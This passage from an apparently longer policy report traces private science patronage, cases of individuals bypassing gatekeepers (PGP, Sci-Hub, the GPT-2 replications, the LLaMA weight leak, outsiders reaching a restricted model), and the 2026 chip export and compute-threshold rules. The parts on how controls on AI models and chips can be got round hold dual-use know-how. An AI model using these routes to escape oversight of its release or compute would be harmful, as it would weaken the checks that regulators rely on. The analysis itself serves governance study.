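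Donors preferred funding buildings and instruments to funding salaries. In the 1880s the director of Harvard's observatory sought an endowment for continuing research, but few patrons were interested at first. Some donors also caused trouble. In Albany, donors built the Dudley Observatory before consulting any scientists, and the quarrel that followed ended with two of them barricading themselves inside. Leander McCormick lost much of his fortune after promising a telescope to the University of Virginia, and supplied less than half the money.

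### A rocket that needed a bigger budget

Robert Goddard, a physics professor, flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926. The mining magnate Daniel Guggenheim gave him $50,000, or about $3 million in 2015 dollars when adjusted for the rise in workers' pay, and the family's foundation later added about $20,000 a year. Over 11 years and 48 test flights, Goddard's team developed much of the basic technology of liquid-fuel rockets.

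When one of his rockets climbed 2.3 kilometres, his backers encouraged him to go higher on the same budget. In Germany, Wernher von Braun's team won enormous military support with a 1934 flight of 1.7 kilometres.

Salter (2017), in a review of the book version of *The Long Space Age*, notes that private sources gave Goddard most of his money, but this is true only after adjusting for wages. In unadjusted dollars, MacDonald lists $217,000 from private sources and $230,000 from the American military. MacDonald concludes that the United States could send probes and people into space only once public money arrived, in sums at least ten times what private donors had given.

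### Weaver's programme for biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician, to run its natural science division, which had roughly $2 million a year. Until then, Rockefeller's charities had given the physical sciences nearly four times as much as biology. Weaver persuaded the trustees to favor biology instead and to pay for work that applied the tools of physics and chemistry to living things.

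Weaver's own account, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*, puts the programme's spending from 1932 to 1958 at $88.3 million. Of this, $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. Over 62% of the money paid directly for research and 13.5% for training, uses that the observatory donors had mostly ignored. Less than 8% went to buildings and endowments.

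Before the Second World War, the U.S. federal government supported almost no basic research at universities. Its science funding went mostly to practical work such as coastal and geological surveys.

Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938. The same year, the foundation gave Linus Pauling a grant to study the structure of haemoglobin, according to History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"*. Historians disagree about how much the field owed to the foundation, which spent only about $3.3 million over 27 years on work that joined biology to physics. Weaver plausibly sped up a change that some scientists already wanted, by funding them when few others would.

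After 1945 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation and the armed services began funding biology on a far larger scale. The foundation cut back parts of its American programme and spent a larger share of its money abroad.

### A banker's private laboratory

The physicist Alvarez (1983) writes in *Alfred Lee Loomis* that most scientists before 1900 were rich men who paid for their own work. He calls Loomis the last great amateur of this kind. Loomis worked on Wall Street by day and did physics on evenings and weekends in his own laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York.

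Many leading scientists came to work at Loomis's laboratory, mostly as visitors, according to Chance's (2003) review of the book *Tuxedo Park*. It is unclear how much Loomis spent. He probably made it easier for established physicists to do good work, but there is little sign that he brought new people into science.

No gatekeeper had rejected this research. Loomis mattered because he already knew a great deal about microwaves when the United States suddenly needed airborne radar. He closed his laboratory in 1940 and moved his work to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Lee Loomis* says he offered most of that project's funding. This probably overstates his share, since radar was one of the country's two top-priority wartime research projects. By then, his knowledge and contacts seem to have mattered more than his money.

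### The pill

Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill is perhaps the clearest case of one person paying for research that every institution avoided. McCormick had a biology degree from MIT and had inherited a fortune from her husband. She asked Margaret Sanger, who had campaigned for birth control for decades, how to spend it, and Sanger suggested developing a pill.

Thirty states still restricted contraception. In Fresh Air's *The Great Bluff That Led To A 'Magical' Pill* (2015), the writer Jonathan Eig says that no government or university money went into the pill, and that the drug company Searle contributed a little near the end. He told National Geographic (2014) that even Planned Parenthood, which grew out of Sanger's work, was reluctant because the project seemed so risky.

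Gregory Pincus, an expert on mammalian reproduction, agreed to do the research. Harvard had let him go in the 1930s, and he was working at a small foundation in Worcester, Massachusetts. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* (2024), McCormick kept asking how much he needed until he gave an offhand figure of $125,000, then wrote a cheque for $40,000 and promised the rest. PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* dates that cheque to 8 June 1953, but American Heritage puts the meeting in early 1951.

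Estimates of her total gift also vary. American Heritage puts it at nearly $2 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning birth control* puts it at over $2 million, or about $20 million in today's money, with yearly gifts of $150,000 to $180,000. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, remembered only "some few hundred thousand dollars" in the oral history Columbia University Libraries' *Mary Lasker*. The larger figure is more believable because it comes with a yearly rate and agrees with the separate account in American Heritage, but some of that money may have come after the pill was on sale.

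She did not have to pay for all the science. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had shown in 1937 that the hormone progesterone stops rabbits from ovulating, and Pincus's colleague Min-Chueh Chang began by repeating their experiment in April 1951. That year, according to Scientific American, a chemist at the drug company Syntex made a similar compound that people could take by mouth. Turning these findings into a contraceptive still required someone willing to pay for the work.

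Some of the drawbacks of avoiding the gatekeepers fell on patients. Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock first gave progesterone to women who had come to Rock for help with infertility. Rock thought a rest might help them conceive later, but he and Pincus were also testing a contraceptive, and the law did not then require informed consent.

The pill went on sale in 1960, and Searle made large profits from it. Public funders still spent little on fertility control. Lasker recalled that the NIH was giving it only about $6 million a year out of a budget of $880 million, or about 0.7%, largely because it feared Catholic congressmen.

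From 1969 to 1978 the American heiress Lillian Lincoln Howell gave at least $95,000 towards British research on in vitro fertilisation, according to *IVF*, a history of the women who helped develop the technique. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to support that work from 1971.

### When a state is already paying

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter formed a company, later called Celera, to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Sulston (2002), who led the British part of the rival public effort, the Human Genome Project, writes in *The Common Thread* that the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put up $300 million or more. This was corporate money rather than patronage, but the case still shows what a large private sum does when governments are already funding the same work.

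Some people urged the US government to stop funding the public project, arguing that Celera would finish first. The public project instead moved up its target date. In June 2000, the two sides jointly announced a sequence that was about 90% complete. They published their papers the following February, after long negotiations over access to Celera's data.

The public project put its data online every day, and Celera used them. The company said this saved time and about $60 million, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. That was up to a fifth of what Perkin-Elmer had put up. Sulston said Celera could not have produced its sequence without the public data, while Venter told The Scientist in 2004 that a new paper should end "all this whining" (*Celera defends human sequence*). Celera restricted access to its own data and sold subscriptions.

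Private money probably sped up the sequencing of the human genome, but it did little to change who could study it, since the public project was already releasing the sequence for free. Closed AI companies have the same advantage over patrons who publish, because they can use open methods and data without giving anything back.

### How much science do patrons pay for?

These stories are unrepresentative, because people remember the gifts that worked. Broader data suggest that most patrons support research that already has money.

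Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, estimates that philanthropy provides almost 30% of annual research funds at the 50 American universities that spend the most on research. The federal government provides around 60% and industry under 6%. But about two-thirds of the philanthropic share is universities' own spending, which Murray treats as coming mainly from gifts and endowments. That spending also includes overheads that universities absorb, so 30% may be too high. Foundations and similar funders, whose grants are easier to identify, provide 9% to 10% of research funds.

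The share also depends on what counts as research. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* cites an estimate that foundations paid $4.3 billion of America's biomedical research costs in 2007, just over 4% of a total of about $100 billion, which is far more than universities spend.

In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) used tax records from 685,397 American nonprofits for 2010 to 2019. They found that by 2019 donors gave research institutions about $30 billion a year, close to what the NIH distributes. However, donors earmark only 30% to 40% of gifts to universities for research, so the amount comparable to NIH funding would be roughly $9 billion to $12 billion.

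Murray compared gifts of more than $10 million with federal grants to see whether donors fill gaps:

| Field | Share of large gifts, 2005–11 | Share of federal funding, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 57% | 35% |
| Life sciences | 15% | 26% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 4% | 14% |
| All applied fields, including medicine | 73% | 56% |

Medicine already received the most federal money, and donors favoured it even more. Murray found some exceptions. The Gates Foundation transformed funding for malaria, and when the Bush administration restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, Harvard scientists raised $40 million from private donors in under two years. A category as broad as medicine can also hide funding gaps in fields within it, such as malaria. But the figures give little support to the idea that patrons usually fund work that nobody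 else will.

Shekhtman and colleagues found that patrons tend to give locally and to keep funding the same recipients. About 49% of the money stays in the donor's own state, compared with an expected 4.5% if location didn't matter. About 69% of grants repeat the following year, and after seven years a donor has a nearly 90% chance of continuing to fund the same recipient, usually with about the same amount. A scientist with a new idea and no existing donor may find private money no easier to get than public money. But private gifts are spread more widely, because the top 200 recipients receive about a third of them, compared with 80% of NIH and National Science Foundation grants.

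Neither study can show what scientists would have done without the gifts. A donor who adds 5% to a crowded field's funding might still pay for the one project the government turned down.

### When private money made a difference

| Case | Could a patron cover the cost? | Could money hire the skills? | Had others left the work undone? | What ended the patron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatories | Yes, though often not the running costs | Yes | Yes | Nothing did for a long time |
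| Goddard's rockets | Only the early ones | Yes | Largely, in the United States | Military budgets |
| Weaver's biology | Only a useful part of it | Yes | Largely | Federal funding after 1945 |
| Loomis's laboratory | Yes, until the war | Yes | Not clearly | Wartime research |
| The pill | Yes | Yes | Yes | It worked, and a company sold it |
| Celera | Yes, for a large company | Yes | No | The public project kept pace |

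A patron's effect seems to depend most on how neglected the field is. Celera had more money and staff than McCormick could have provided, yet it changed less about who could do the science because governments were already paying for it. McCormick's $2 million had a large effect because so many institutions had declined to spend anything.

A patron has to be able to pay for the work and then stop paying. The pill needed a few years of research before Searle could take over, and a telescope works for decades once built. But after each of Goddard's successes, the next rocket needed a bigger budget.

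A patron also has to be able to hire people with the necessary skills. Pincus was available partly because Harvard had let him go, and McCormick could pay him without outbidding anyone. A patron who wants to hire experienced AI researchers today has to compete with the richest companies in the industry.

Some patrons have had their largest effect by attracting government support. In 2011 the private Kavli and Gatsby foundations and the Allen Institute for Brain Science called a meeting on neuroscience and nanotechnology that led to the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme with government backing, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*. The field got much more money, though the organisers gave up any chance of leading it alone.

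Patrons kept their place longest in astronomy. McCray (2004), in *National Observatories*, a historian's reply to readers, notes that private donors to optical astronomy stayed generous after the federal government became a major funder, unlike those in nuclear physics. Slow growth in costs is probably part of the reason. By workers' pay, Palomar cost about twice as much as Lick, and 52 years separated them. At the 3.5× yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a frontier AI training run doubles in under seven months:

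doubling time = 12 months × log 2 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 6.6 months

A fortune that could buy the world's best telescope in 1876 could still have bought one close to the best decades later. In AI, a frontier training run will cost about 43 times as much in three years, so a fortune that can buy a frontier model this year probably won't be enough to buy one then. So far, it is mostly investors who have outspent private patrons in AI, as governments did in earlier science.

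### Telescopes and model weights

A telescope can serve only a few people at once. If it has 300 clear nights a year and each astronomer needs ten, it can serve 30 astronomers a year, and the owner has to choose them. To admit another, the owner has to turn someone away or build a second telescope.

Published weights have no such limit. Everyone who downloads a model gets a full copy, and the thousandth copy costs the patron no more than the second. The hardware to run it becomes the scarce resource. A model that its owner keeps private and rents out is more like a telescope, because the owner's machines can answer only so many requests and the owner decides who may send them.

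Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. An observatory's trustees who give time to the wrong astronomer can correct this the following year, but a patron who publishes a dangerous model can't undo the release. None of the earlier patrons had to worry much about this. McCormick perhaps came closest, because the pill she funded could have harmed the women who took it, but doctors could still have stopped prescribing it and regulators could have stopped its sale.

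The public genome sequence is a better comparison for open weights, because anyone could copy it and nobody could take it back. It helped Celera as well as university scientists, just as an open model helps the leading laboratories. But the sequence stays useful because the human genome hardly changes, while a better model usually overtakes an open one within months. A patron who wants an effect as lasting as Lick's would have to keep paying for new models, or pay for the data, methods and trained people that later models can draw on. The second option is closer to what Weaver did.

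## When individuals went round the gatekeepers

Katharine McCormick paid for research that institutions did not want to fund. Other people have gone further, doing what an institution had forbidden or publishing what it was holding back. Few of them were rich, because doing so often costs very little. Their cases help in judging whether anyone could stop a patron from releasing a model, or reverse the release.

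### Encryption, journal articles and gun files

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that lets anyone use strong encryption for email. US law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Zimmermann needed skill and months of unpaid work, during which he missed five mortgage payments, but he did not need approval from any investor or supplier. Friends put the program online, and copies soon reached other countries.

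US Customs investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books. The government could not have recalled PGP once it had been out for a few days, and it relaxed the rules in 2000.

Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, started Sci-Hub in 2011 to give people free copies of journal articles that publishers sell. Copyright law prohibited this, but she got the articles using university logins. In 2017 a New York court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million, which it has little chance of collecting while she stays in Russia. Publishers have taken away many of the site's web addresses, but it has moved to a new one each time.

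Sci-Hub's collection of more than 80 million papers is probably safe, because other people keep copies of it. But it is slowly going out of date, because adding new papers requires fresh logins and a site that stays online. After publishers sued Elbakyan in India in 2020, she largely stopped adding papers while she fought the case, and in 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered Indian internet providers to block the site.

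Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published files in 2013 for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The company that leased him a printer had taken it back when it learned what he planned, so he found another. Within days the State Department told him to remove the files, citing arms-export rules, and he did. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times and posted them elsewhere. Years of litigation followed, including a 2018 settlement that would have let him publish and a court order that blocked it, but none of it affected the copies already in circulation.

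### Gene-edited babies and 100 tons of iron

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Chinese guidelines forbade starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, and a court later found that his team had forged ethics papers. Unlike Zimmermann, he depended on other people at every step, including embryologists, doctors and couples willing to take part.

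A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created gene-edited babies, and China then added a specific ban to its criminal law. Nobody can reverse the edits, which the children may pass on to their own children. But the practice did not spread. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to do something similar, but Russia's health ministry called it premature, and no resulting birth has come to light.

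Russ George, an American businessman, had a similar one-off success. In July 2012 he dumped 100 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific from a ship off British Columbia to make algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Skibba calls it the largest known geoengineering experiment at the time in *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable*. A Haida village, Old Massett, provided about C$2.5 million because it hoped the algae would feed its salmon.

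Canadian officials searched the project's offices the following year, the village's company dropped George, and the parties to the main treaty on ocean dumping agreed on an amendment to regulate such projects. Nobody could take the iron back out, but the bloom faded within months. George's earlier company, Planktos, had planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands in 2007, but it met fierce opposition, ran out of money and gave up in 2008.

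### Balloons, and the lone rich geoengineer

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* gives the company's history. It began in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would ban such work. The company moved to Nevada and California. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities, but it was still launching balloons in February 2026. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, its founder, Luke Iseman, says "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

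By April 2024 Make Sunsets had raised over $1.2 million from venture capital firms, according to Michigan Public (2024). Green Prophet reported one month in which the company took in $9,414 and spent $40,135. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that it had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. No regulator has stopped the company in the United States, but its investors could do so by not investing again.

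More cautious researchers have had less success. A Harvard team spent nine years on an experiment to release a small amount of chalk from a balloon, funded mostly by foundations and philanthropists. It abandoned a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. Private money could not make up for the team's lack of consent. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington experiment that sprayed salt particles over the sea. Stardust, another start-up, has raised far more than Make Sunsets and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

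Opponents can stop a university more easily than a tiny company that doesn't ask permission, because the university has a reputation and public funding to lose. That is a poor way to choose who experiments. Open AI models could have the same problem if only the careful developers hold back.

The political scientist David Victor raised the possibility that a wealthy individual could geoengineer the planet alone, according to MIT Technology Review. An essay from the Environmental Defense Fund calls such a person a "billionaire greenfinger". In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering*, Victor argued that the world would soon need norms for this technology and doubted that treaties could establish them. The worry rests on the low cost of geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that using it to stop or reverse global warming would have a direct cost of $1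 billion to $10 billion a year.

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a programme that would make the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. It puts the cost of large-scale deployment in the tens of billions of dollars a year, which the richest individuals might barely be able to afford. At $20 billion a year, a fortune of $200 billion would last ten years. The particles stay in the stratosphere for a few years at most, so the cooling would fade soon after the money ran out.

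Horton and colleagues think money is not the main obstacle. The programme would need a fleet of specially designed aircraft, from under a hundred to several hundred, and no such fleet exists. Only a few companies could build the aircraft, and they depend so heavily on their governments that they would almost certainly refuse a project their governments opposed. The fleet would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics on both sides of the equator. Horton and colleagues conclude that about ten states could run the programme, but only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

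They chose an extreme programme, and admit that it would not be sensible. A slower or regional one would need fewer aircraft, so their argument does not rule out a lone actor who is content with less. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explore another route, in which groups without any state behind them release many small balloons. That would avoid the aircraft makers, but the amounts are daunting. Make Sunsets told the American regulator that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, half of which by weight is sulphur. The programme that Horton and colleagues describe needs at least a million tons of sulphur a year:

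1,000,000 tons ÷ 0.05 tons = 20 million times as much

Make Sunsets will let anyone use its patented method without paying royalties, according to Geoengineering Monitor. But unlike a program, which is complete once copied, the method still requires its user to buy and launch every balloon.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce it and hoped the delay would give others time to prepare. Within six months, students had made two attempts to reproduce it.

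Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, describes his attempt to replicate GPT-2 in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used this kind of model before. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google covered the expensive part by giving him a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's, through a programme for researchers. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

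After talking to OpenAI's staff and an AI safety researcher, Leahy decided to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, mainly because he thought developers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous. He also learned that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* reports that on one test of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79. He thought his copy probably wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Releasing it would have changed little, so the case is only weak evidence that persuasion works when the stakes are high. A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI.

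Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. Google supplied the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues value at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no experience with language models and adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model. Their copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's original on most tests. They argued that delaying release only works if a model is hard to reproduce, and that so many people could reproduce this one that publishing it was reasonable. They also released their training text, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

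"So many people" was an exaggeration in 2019, when few students had access to $50,000 worth of computing. Google supplied the computing and was in effect these students' patron, although they wrote that this did not mean it endorsed their views.

OpenAI published the full model that November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that determined people can reproduce a language model even if its developer doesn't release it. Readers also rated the largest version only slightly more convincing than the next size down, which was already public (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). OpenAI said it was following its original plan, so the students may not have sped up the release.

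### A leak, and a break-in

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, under a licence that barred commercial use. A week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The leaker didn't have to train anything and needed only access to one copy. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all the tests Meta reported. Its leak was the first of a large technology company's private model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

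Meta asked websites to take the files down, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed at least one copy. The files also circulated on BitTorrent, which passes them directly between users' computers, so no single website could remove them. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta it should have expected this and asked what it had done to assess the risk.

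Meta became more open after the leak. A few months later it released its next model, Llama 2, under a licence that let nearly all companies use it commercially, according to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*. The leak may have encouraged this, but Meta already had a culture of publishing research and did not plan to make money by selling models.

In a similar case in April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed where the company was running it. Access to a service does not give someone a copy of the weights, so Anthropic can close the way in, whereas Meta could do nothing about files on strangers' computers.

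### What made a bypass last

| Case | Gate | Could strangers copy the result? | One-off cost? | Friendly jurisdiction? | Supplier who could refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1991 | US export controls | Yes | Yes | No | None | Lasted |
| Sci-Hub, 2011 | Copyright | Yes, the archive | No | Yes, Russia | Universities and web registries | Archive lasted, few new papers |
| Ocean iron, 2012 | Rules on ocean dumping | No | No | No | Funder and ship | Not repeated |
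| Gun files, 2013 | US arms-export rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but he replaced it | Lasted |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Chinese medical rules | No | No | No | Doctors and clinics | Edits permanent, practice stopped |
| GPT-2 copy, 2019 | OpenAI's decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, no law forbade it | Google, which agreed | Lasted |
| Make Sunsets, since 2022 | Scientists' opposition, Mexico's ban | The method only | No | Yes, the US so far | Investors | Continues, no measurable effect |
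| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta's licence | Yes | Yes, almost free | Not needed, leaker anonymous | Websites, but others replaced them | Lasted |
| Mythos access, 2026 | Anthropic's restrictions | Not from access alone | No | Unclear | Anthropic itself | Anthropic can end it |

These cases differ most clearly in whether others could copy the work. PGP and the gun files lasted because people could copy them, even though their makers lived under the government that objected. A friendly jurisdiction matters more to people who have to keep operating, such as Elbakyan and Iseman. Cost also matters more to them, since Make Sunsets has to pay for every balloon rather than paying once, as Zimmermann did.

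Suppliers have their power before the first copy exists. If Google had turned the Brown students down, they probably wouldn't have made their copy that summer. The printer company did refuse Wilson, but he could buy a printer from plenty of other sellers.

A permanent change doesn't necessarily spread widely. He Jiankui's gene edits are as permanent as anything in the table, but they affect only three children and their descendants, because anyone who wants to repeat his work has to find their own clinic.

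Gatekeepers also seem to respond differently to the two kinds of act. The American government loosened its encryption rules, and OpenAI and Meta published more, while China tightened its law after the gene-edited babies, and governments tightened the treaty on ocean dumping. This makes sense if gatekeepers keep only the rules they can still enforce, though the American government, OpenAI and Meta also had other reasons for loosening.

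### Bypasses that nobody hears about

These cases make going round a gatekeeper look easier than it is, because most of the famous attempts succeeded. Suppose 100 people try and 10 succeed. If the public hears about nine of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the known attempts will have succeeded, although the true success rate is 10%.

The failures of Planktos, Rebrikov and Leahy's first model are on record mostly because journalists or other researchers were already paying attention. A student whose training run crashed in 2019, or a scientist whose clinic refused, left no record. AI Impacts instead studies tempting technologies that people chose not to pursue. Its researchers think that large countries have held back from geoengineering because the risks are too poorly understood, and that opposition from climate scientists and some environmental groups prevents the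 research.

Some successes are hidden too. Michigan Public reports that nobody knows how many groups are exploring solar geoengineering, because some keep their work quiet. Someone who copies a company's weights and uses them privately also has reason to keep quiet. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how often people get round gatekeepers. It is somewhat better evidence of why some bypasses last, since the difference between a file and a shipload of iron is the same regardless of who became famous. But there are only nine cases, and others might not fit the pattern.

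### Could anyone stop a patron's model?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Anyone who wants to stop the release has to act earlier, while the patron still needs chips, staff and data from other people.

How well that works depends on how many suppliers there are. If each of k suppliers refuses with probability r, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is:

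chance = 1 − r^k

If 80% of suppliers would refuse and each decides independently, a patron with three to choose from has a 49% chance of finding a willing one, and a patron with 20 has a 99% chance. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with suppliers in place of developers. Suppliers who all follow the same government, as the aircraft makers do, will tend to refuse together, so having more of them to choose from helps much less.

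A patron who wants 10,000 connected H100s probably depends on a few suppliers, a little as a lone geoengineer would. Buying the chips in advance, as Jed McCaleb's nonprofit did, removes most of that dependence. At a much smaller scale, the Puro-2B team trained its model on gaming cards despite NVIDIA's restrictive licence terms. Fine-tuning an open model usually takes even less computing power. It is hard to see which supplier could stop a determined patron from producing models of that size.

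Staff could also refuse, but the GPT-2 copies suggest that refusal is a weak barrier once others have published good code. Distillation from a closed model is easier to block because it depends on access that the model's owner controls.

A model's size also limits how freely it spreads after release. People could run PGP on an ordinary computer, and they can do the same with a small model. But most people would have to rent a server to run a model the size of Kimi K3, and the rental company could turn them away. A patron who wants a release that no one can obstruct would do better with a small model, though it will be less capable.

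Like Sci-Hub's archive, a published model stays available but goes out of date, which removes only some of the danger. Software makers can fix the flaws an old model can find, but a model that gave real help with a biological weapon could still do so years later.

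## What rules can reach a privately funded model

A patron who wants to release a model needs chips or rented computers, and often another developer's model weights or outputs to build on. The patron then needs somewhere to publish the model, and users of a large model need a company to run it. Governments and companies can set rules at each of these steps. As of December 2026, most of these rules depend on the developer's nationality, revenue or amount of compute, and a rich person in California or London who spends $5 million on a model has few duties under them.

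### Buying chips and renting them

American export law is the main control on who can buy AI chips. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials worry that buyers pass chips on, unless the final user has its headquarters in the United States. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a university in São Paulo, but not to an American company's office there.

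The rule also covers chips that people use over the internet. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the shipping controls by using data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed. An H100 counts for about 16,000:

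12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

This is a serious obstacle for Chinese companies near the frontier. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Z.ai may not release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, until 2027. But a Chinese patron with a modest goal could do a lot with 750 chips. Running DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours of training on 750 H100s would take about 155 days. The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so the patron might have to share it.

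The rule doesn't cover patrons elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues suggest a broader check, in which large cloud providers verify who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and find ways to shut down harmful models quickly. Providers have cut off customers before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But customer checks don't reach people who own their chips, such as Jed McCaleb's nonprofit with its 24,000 H100s or the Puro-2B team, whose 96 gaming cards were together about as fast as 20 H100s. The burden on harmless research would depend on how many chips triggered the checks. If they started at 1,000 chips, hardly any university group would have to explain its work to a cloud provider.

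### Compute thresholds in Europe and America

The European Union, California and New York all use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU's AI Act has two such thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer must give information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can give a model trained with less compute the same classification if it judges the model equally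 capable.

A privately funded developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model nobody outside the developer uses may fall under the Act.

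The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a patron with no sales, the maximum would be €15 million. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An amendment this year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but its rules for general-purpose models already apply.

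The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes full effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning by the developer, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and updating it every year, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, these developers must register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

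The revenue test exempts patrons almost completely, because a patron who gives models away earns no revenue from them. By contrast, the first version of New York's law applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. It exempted universities, and it also counted some models distilled from frontier ones if their compute cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. A patron could now train a model above 10^26 FLOP and publish it with only the lighter duties, unless regulators count the revenue of the patron's other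 companies.

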